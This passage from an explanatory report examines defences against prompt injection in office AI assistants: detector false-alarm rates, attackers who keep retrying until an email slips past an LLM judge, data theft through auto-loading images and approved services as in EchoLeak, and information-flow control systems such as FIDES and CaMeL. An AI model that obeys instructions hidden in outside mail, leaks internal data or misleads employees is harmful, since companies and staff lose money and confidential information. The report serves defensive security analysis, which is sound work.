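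Anthropic reasonably considers the Shade tests far easier for the attacker than real life, since a real attacker doesn't know the exact set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating the chance that an email will fool an assistant. The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate by four fifths against Opus 5, but by only about a fifth against Sonnet 5.

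All of these tests gave the model tools, so none measured how often hostile text changes a summary. Khodayari and colleagues' test of web injections used text alone, but most of the injections were crude. A company buying a text-only assistant therefore has no comparable figure for how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

These rates also go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers prompt injection again.

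A vendor's choice of headline also matters. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Researchers cited by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both could be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

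### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a filter screens 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000 a day
- Missed attacks: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, or about 10 in 100 days

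The chance that a flagged message is hostile is 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 genuine messages. Catching every attack would barely change the proportion, because almost all the alarms come from genuine messages.

At the LLM judge's 5% error rate on the Enron emails, the same company would get about 50,000 false alarms a day. Prompt Shields made no errors on those emails, but 1,000 emails are too few to establish its error rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.3% of genuine mail would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, and it would produce 3,000 false alarms a day at this company.

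The harm done by a false alarm depends on how flagged messages are handled. Security staff cannot investigate 1,000 messages a day to find ten hostile ones. If the software simply keeps flagged messages out of the context, nobody has to investigate them, but the assistant ignores any genuine mail that was flagged by mistake. A purchasing manager who asks it to compare three bids could get a comparison of only two. Telling the user that something has been left out, as Google's warning may do, is therefore part of the defence.

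### Why a fixed test overstates protection

The 99% catch rate in this example holds only if attackers keep sending the same kinds of message. An attacker who finds a message that the filter misses can send it again. If all ten hostile messages the next day were copies of it, the filter would miss all ten, instead of one every ten days. Its score on the original test would still be 99%.

The contest shows how large this gap can be. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the LLM judge on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant call its mail tool, and it caught 99.4% of them. Yet 32% of the teams that attacked the judge at the fourth level got past it. Many of the emails in the later test were aimed at other defences, whereas those teams were targeting the judge and could keep changing their emails until one worked.

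Detectors can also become less effective as attacks change. An updated version of Prompt Shields caught 68% of the successful emails from the first phase but only 49% of those from the second. TaskTracker did better on the second set, so the new attacks were not harder for every detector to catch. Participants may have learned to write emails that looked normal without learning to hide the emails' effect on the model.

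Models trained against injection have the same problem. Fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, many of which use only a few templates, worked on Meta SecAlign, but 32% of the contest's attacks did. For GPT-5, the success rate rose from at most 0.2% on other agent benchmarks to 23% on the contest's attacks. Newer models may have improved. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on patterns from the contest, 18% worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2, but the team didn't refine the attacks that failed.

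Updating a benchmark can have a similar effect. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark when Opus 5 came out. Anthropic's September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model. The new attacks are probably the main reason for the increase, but Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers such as Gray Swan to keep its blocking classifiers on, and those classifiers passed some requests to an older model.

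An attacker can succeed more often just by trying repeatedly, even without a better attack. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, a difference that a single average hides.

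### The case for imperfect detection

Detection is still useful. In the first phase of the contest, about 24,400 emails made the assistant try to send exactly the message the attacker wanted, and detectors flagged 88% of them. Successful teams needed nearly six times as many submissions to get past the LLM judge as to get past Prompt Shields. The extra submissions are an inconvenience in a contest, but hundreds of suspicious emails to one company would give its security staff many chances to notice the attack.

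A real outsider also has less information than the contestants did. When an attack fails, they usually can't tell whether a filter caught the email or the employee never asked a relevant question. They may be able to practise on their own copy of the product, as security researchers do, but that takes time and money, and the vendor might notice. These obstacles should discourage criminals who can make money from ordinary phishing, but probably not a patient attacker with a valuable target.

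An alert can help even when it comes too late to protect one employee. Security staff can look for the same email in other mailboxes, and the vendor can add it to the classifier's training data. Ten similar alerts from one sender are much easier to spot among 1,000 false alarms than ten unrelated ones.

Abdelnabi and colleagues think future detectors should consider whom an instruction addresses, whether it fits the current task and whether the user asked for it. Such a detector might allow a supplier's request for a signed contract but flag a request to change how the assistant describes other suppliers. These criteria would be harder to apply to a request that a genuine sender could plausibly make of the reader.

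Microsoft advises companies to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it. Its own policy is that an injection that gets past every detector should still not harm customers.

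## Limiting what an answer can reveal or trigger

Some defences still work after hostile text has manipulated the model's output, because they limit what the model receives or what the app does with its answer. Microsoft uses several, including controls on data access, requests for user consent and fixed rules that block known exfiltration routes. Most of them are better at stopping leaks than at protecting an employee from a false answer.

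### Permissions and sensitivity labels

An attacker who manipulates an assistant's answer to an employee can steal only what the assistant can retrieve for that employee, so removing access that people no longer need reduces the possible loss. Old permissions are easy to overlook. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) imagines an analyst who can open a library of board papers because someone gave a project group access three years earlier. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, it summarises the board papers because the permissions allow it to.

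Narrower permissions do less to limit leaks through the employees an attacker would most like to reach, because those employees need confidential data for their work. A purchasing manager has to see rival bids, and a finance director has to see the forecast.

Sensitivity labels can help a company keep a document open to employees but out of Copilot's answers. According to Bertram, an administrator has to combine a label such as "Highly Confidential" with a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from processing items with that label, and the rule requires a premium licence. A stricter option is a label that encrypts the file without granting the right to extract its text. Copilot then can't summarise the file in any app, but employees can't copy from it either.

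The rule misses anything that nobody has labelled. According to Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, it also doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive. The rule can't check files that a user uploads with a question, and an answer may still list a blocked file among its references, which is a problem if the title is revealing. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Microsoft's Cowork assistant that would cover unlabelled items already classified as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

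Even a correctly written rule can fail. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails with confidential labels from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although companies had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first noticed the problem on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", and a fix was rolling out a week later. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems, according to TechInformed, but the public notices did not give the number of customers or emails involved. The notice appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. According to TahawulTech, the NHS told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information.

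In its defence, Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, DIGIT reported. That is true of permissions, but these rules are meant to keep certain emails out of the assistant's context even when the employee is allowed to read them. The fault involved no outsider, but while it lasted, a company that relied on these rules had less protection against an attack like EchoLeak than it believed.

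A company that doesn't want to rely on labeling every file can use Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends using it alongside the rule.

### Keeping outside mail out of internal answers

EchoLeak and ReLeak both began with an outsider's email. In July 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a rule that keeps external emails out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested it with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also applies to emails that arrived before the company switched it on, so the same question can get a different answer afterward.

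This rule keeps the outsider's words from reaching the model, so it protects against deception as well as leaks, unlike most defences that assume the model has been fooled. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, notes that the rule is off by default and that Microsoft plans a general release in February 2027. When the rule hides something, Copilot notifies the user that information has been restricted.

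The rule compares the sender's domain with the company's domains and doesn't inspect the content. It therefore treats mail from a sister company with a separate Microsoft 365 account as external, even if the two accounts are formally linked. It would probably treat an outsider's message as internal once a colleague had forwarded it. Shared documents and web pages need other controls.

Administrators should also test the rule before relying on it. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) found that the rule took days to have any effect, although Microsoft's administration portal showed synchronisation as complete.

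The rule makes the assistant less useful to the purchasing manager, who needs help with suppliers' emails more than with anything else. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out more generally that untrusted sources may hold information the task requires. A company can limit this loss by applying the rule only to some employees, such as executives, who are likely targets and may depend less on outside mail.

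Reddy and Gujral suggest a more flexible design, in which the assistant would answer from internal sources by default, use outside material only when the user asked for it, and never combine the two in one answer. The manager could then get a summary of a supplier's email, and the model would have no internal data to leak while writing it. The design fails when the manager asks whether the supplier's offer fits the budget, because the answer needs both the email and internal data.

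### Images, links and the services behind them

If an assistant has to combine outside mail with internal data, the app can still block anything in its answers that would carry data out. Administrators of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, can block all images and clickable links in an assistant's answers. According to Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs*, the user sees a brief notice in place of each blocked item. This setting doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it also prevents the assistant from linking to its sources.

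Microsoft chose a looser rule for Copilot Chat. Neowin reports that Copilot Chat no longer removes a link that also appears in the material it used for the answer. When a user clicks a link, the assistant checks the link's reputation and warns the user if it is malicious.

How much this weakens the protection depends on how closely the links have to match. A link copied unchanged from an email can't contain data that the model has just retrieved, so a strict comparison would still prevent this kind of leak. But it would not stop a false security alert from including a link taken from the outsider's own email. The reputation check might catch that link, but only if someone had already identified the site as malicious.

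The simplest remedy for approved services that fetch outside addresses is to take them off the approved list. If the app needs outside images, Reddy and Gujral recommend fetching them through a proxy, an intermediate server that the vendor controls. One version, which they call a signed media proxy, accepts an address only if it carries a valid, short-lived signature. The vendor's software can create the signature but the model can't, so the proxy rejects any address the model invents. The software must not sign addresses just because they appear in an answer.

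Reddy and Gujral also match eight defences to six steps of EchoLeak in a table, where a dash means that they considered the defence irrelevant to that step. The table is theoretical, since they state that they ran no experiments, although one sentence elsewhere in the paper mentions "our tests".

| Defence | Use of internal data | Getting past the classifier | Getting past the link filter | Image that loads itself | Approved service | Whole theft without a click |
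|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text off from trusted text | Stops | Stops | – | – | – | Fails |
| Internal sources only by default | Stops | – | Stops | – | – | Fails |
| Restricting the format of answers | Stops | Stops | Stops | Fails | – | Fails |
| List of allowed or blocked addresses | – | – | Stops | Fails | Stops | Stops |
| Strict content security policy | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
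| Signed media proxy | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Asking a person about outside content | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | – | Stops |
| Monitoring outgoing data | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |

The last column shows a plausible pattern. The defences that stop the whole theft either ask a person or restrict network requests, and those that only separate or filter text fail.

Some entries in the table are harder to accept. It lists internal-only answers as failing to stop the theft, but the paper's text says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since an email that never enters the context can't steer the answer. The table also records a failure for restricting the format of answers, even though the paper recommends removing disallowed images as part of that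 restriction, which should stop an image from loading automatically.

The table covers only the steps of a leak. It has no column for an employee who believes a false answer.

### How information-flow control works

Link filters and approved lists treat every answer alike, whether it contains a board forecast or the canteen menu. Information-flow control applies different rules depending on where the data came from. The idea dates from the 1970s, and in 2025 researchers applied it to AI agents in systems such as Microsoft's FIDES and Google's CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES.

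Every piece of data carries two labels, one for secrecy and one for trust. When software combines data, the result takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of anything that went into it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes this as

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where *z* is data derived from *x* and *y*, ℓ is a label, and ⊔ is the operation that combines two labels, called a join.

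More detailed labels list who may read the data and who could have written it. When data is combined, the join of the labels keeps only the readers who may read every part. It keeps all the possible writers, because anyone who could have written one part could have influenced the whole.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks whether a supplier's offer fits next year's forecast. The context then contains a confidential file and an outsider's email:

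| | May read it | Could have written it | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Manager, finance director | Finance director | Confidential | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | Manager, supplier | Supplier | Not confidential | Untrusted |
| Answer | Manager | Finance director, supplier | Confidential | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues describe two rules that use these labels. The secrecy rule allows data to leave only if everyone who would receive it may read it (*D* ⊆ *S*, where *D* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of permitted readers). The trust rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

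Now suppose the supplier's email makes the model include an image from the supplier's server. Loading the image would send its address to the supplier, so *D* = {supplier}. Since *S* = {manager}, the secrecy rule blocks the request. The trust rule would block it too, because the supplier's email influenced the answer. Neither rule depends on the wording, so rewording the email or disguising the data would not help the supplier.

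The two rules can also work as alternatives, so that an action has to satisfy only one of them. *Flowsh* (2026), a later system for agents, explains that data can then go to someone who normally may not read it, but only when no outsider has influenced the decision. The manager could deliberately send the forecast to an adviser, but a supplier's email could not trigger this.

A text-only assistant would need some changes to use this protection. FIDES normally checks its rules just before an agent uses a tool, and it treats a reply to the user as harmless. But in EchoLeak, the reply itself caused the leak. Costa and colleagues say the rules can also apply to replies, so a text-only assistant could treat every image in an answer as a message to the server that hosts it.

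The software also has to identify who will actually receive the data. If *D* had included only Microsoft, the rule might have allowed EchoLeak's request to Teams. If a service can fetch any address, *D* has to include anyone on the internet.

FIDES labels the user's own messages as public unless a developer changes the setting. That is unsuitable for a company, where a question about a planned takeover can be as confidential as the documents.

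### Two models with different powers

One outsider's email makes the entire context untrusted, because no one can reliably tell which passages the model used. An agent that followed the trust rule would have to stop acting as soon as it read an outside email. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by dividing the work between two models, a design Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

In FIDES, the main model plans the task without seeing untrusted text. The software stores each outside email under a variable name, and the main model handles only the name. If the task requires reading the email, the main model passes the name to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. That model writes a summary, which the software stores under another name, and the main model can send the summary to the user without reading it. When the main model needs information from the email to continue, it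 can ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves almost no room for hostile instructions.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a similar division in Google's system. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, a quarantined model processes untrusted content, and each value carries a record of its origin and of who may access it. The software checks this record before any tool runs.

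Both systems give firmer guarantees than a detector, but the guarantees have limits. FIDES controls direct data flows but does not stop an attacker from inferring information from the sequence of an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's own designers demonstrated two such side channels. These matter less for a text-only assistant, which gives an outsider few actions to observe.

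### The cost in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without any rules and none on FIDES with its rules.

The protection made the agent less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, using two OpenAI models that are now old.

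| Setting | GPT-4o, ordinary agent | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, ordinary agent | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

The workspace setting, which includes email and calendars, is the closest to an office assistant. The loss in score there fell from 16 percentage points with GPT-4o to 5.5 with the stronger o1. Adding the rules to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, without the second model, reduced its workspace score to 37.0%.

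A better model can recover only some of the loss. In about 95% of the workspace tasks, untrusted data doesn't need to determine the agent's next step, so FIDES could in principle complete them. In banking the figure is about 56%, and FIDES already reached that level with o1. Many of the other banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

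Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They estimate that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds, because the quarantined model has to process each one. That estimate is based on GPT-4's speed and is probably out of date.

Both systems were built for agents with tools. A text-only assistant can't make payments or change accounts, so these figures probably overstate what it would lose. If the rules applied only to its images and links, the user would lose some pictures and have to open some sources by hand. Neither paper measures that loss.

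Parts of this approach have reached products. Microsoft announced in May that developers could use FIDES in its Agent Framework (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July, any file Copilot generates has taken the highest sensitivity label among its sources. According to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026), audio summaries saved to OneDrive will follow the same rule, but those kept only in a Copilot notebook will remain unlabelled for now.

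These sensitivity labels apply the idea only to secrecy. If Copilot wrote a report from the confidential forecast and the supplier's email, the label would show that the report was confidential but not that an outsider had contributed to it.

### Why a misleading answer gets through

Suppose the supplier's email makes the assistant wrongly tell the manager that the offer is well within budget. The manager is the only recipient and may read everything in the answer, so *D* = {manager} and the secrecy rule is satisfied. The trust rule has nothing to block because the assistant has taken no action, and the manager then signs the contract.

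Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. One of AgentDojo's attacks makes the agent praise a particular travel destination, and they do not count it as a successful injection because it changes only the text, without altering the agent's plan or leaking confidential data. For a text-only assistant, however, changing the text is one of the two main harms, so the absence of successful attacks on FIDES is not evidence that it would protect employees from manipulation.

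*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such attacks from their aims, and warns that the problem will grow as people act on more text from agents. The quarantined model doesn't solve the problem either. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make that model return an empty summary. Restricting its answers to yes or no would protect the main model from instructions, but a false "yes" to "Does this fit the budget?" could still mislead the manager.

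Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious links, commands and contradictions before displaying it. That would add another detector with the same weaknesses as those that had already missed the email. A stricter rule could ban untrusted text from answers, but then the assistant could not summarise outside mail.

### Showing where an answer came from

The labels don't show whether a sentence is true, so the remaining option is to display them to the reader. Costa and colleagues suggest that an app could put the untrusted label next to an answer, and Reddy and Gujral propose a notice that the answer includes an external source. Such a notice could weaken trust transfer by reminding employees that some of the words may not be the assistant's own.

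A single notice for the whole answer would soon become less useful. Suppose 20% of the messages in a mailbox come from outsiders and the assistant retrieves ten at random. The chance that at least one is from an outsider is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Employees would see the notice on most answers and would probably start to ignore it. It also wouldn't show which sentence to doubt.

Labelling individual sentences would be more useful but much harder. The model's own references are unreliable, as EchoLeak showed, and software that lists every passage in the context can't tell which ones affected a given sentence. Costa and colleagues mention research that finds the passages that influenced an answer and has the model answer again using only those. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label, but it would still be untrusted if those passages included the outsider's email.

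A more dependable method would be to summarise each source separately. If a quarantined model receives only the supplier's email, everything it writes must be based on that email and the request. The app could show the result in a box labelled with the supplier's name, so a false security alert would appear under the name of a company that has no reason to send one. This would also protect the other summaries, because the supplier's email couldn't make the model omit the lawyers' objections when summarising their message.

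The protection would end if another model merged the separate summaries into one recommendation, because the supplier's text could then influence that recommendation. Employees would therefore have to do some of the comparison themselves. A supplier could also still make the summary of its own email misleading, for example by having it omit a penalty clause. The manager would know from the name on the box which supplier to distrust, but would not know that the clause was missing.

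Provenance labels should therefore help most against false alerts, where the sender's identity is the main clue, and least against omissions. Reddy and Gujral leave studies of how users respond to the labels for future work. The labels could backfire, because users can mistake a list of what the assistant read for proof that its answer is correct. Łajewska and Balog found that showing supporting passages made some answers seem more trustworthy.

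### Training and a second channel

Advice to staff doesn't yet fully cover the risks of assistants. Google tells Gemini users to avoid links from untrustworthy sources and to be careful with content from unknown senders. That is sensible for email but does little against an altered answer, because the reader can't see the sender. Permiso observes that companies have trained people to distrust emails but not Copilot's summary panel.

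A specific rule should be easier to follow than a general warning to be sceptical. For example, a company could tell staff that its assistant will never ask them to sign in, change a password or call a number. Participants in the study by Francia and colleagues were especially suspicious of messages that came through the wrong channel, and this rule would make an assistant's summary the wrong channel for such requests. The rule shouldn't cover every warning, because Gemini displays genuine ones about hostile content.

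Microsoft describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defence. An agent can pause and ask before it sends an email. With a text-only assistant, the employee carries out the action, so the company has to build the pause into its own procedures. Frequent requests for approval become less effective because people start to approve them without reading. Costa and colleagues warn of this fatigue and add that attackers can manipulate the person approving.

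Requiring confirmation for a few important decisions makes more sense than asking employees to judge every answer. A company could require confirmation through a second channel for any change to a supplier's bank details, payment above a certain amount or request for a password. The employee would call a number already on file or open the account page directly, without using contact details from the answer. Asking the assistant whether the request is genuine would not count, since the same hostile text could influence its reply.

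This check works even when the employee suspects nothing, because the type of decision triggers it. It works well against false alerts and payment fraud, since a phone call can quickly show that a request is false. A slanted comparison of bids is harder to catch because there may be no single claim to confirm. For a large contract, someone could compare the original bids before seeing the assistant's summary. That loses much of the time the assistant saved, so few companies would do it for routine purchases.
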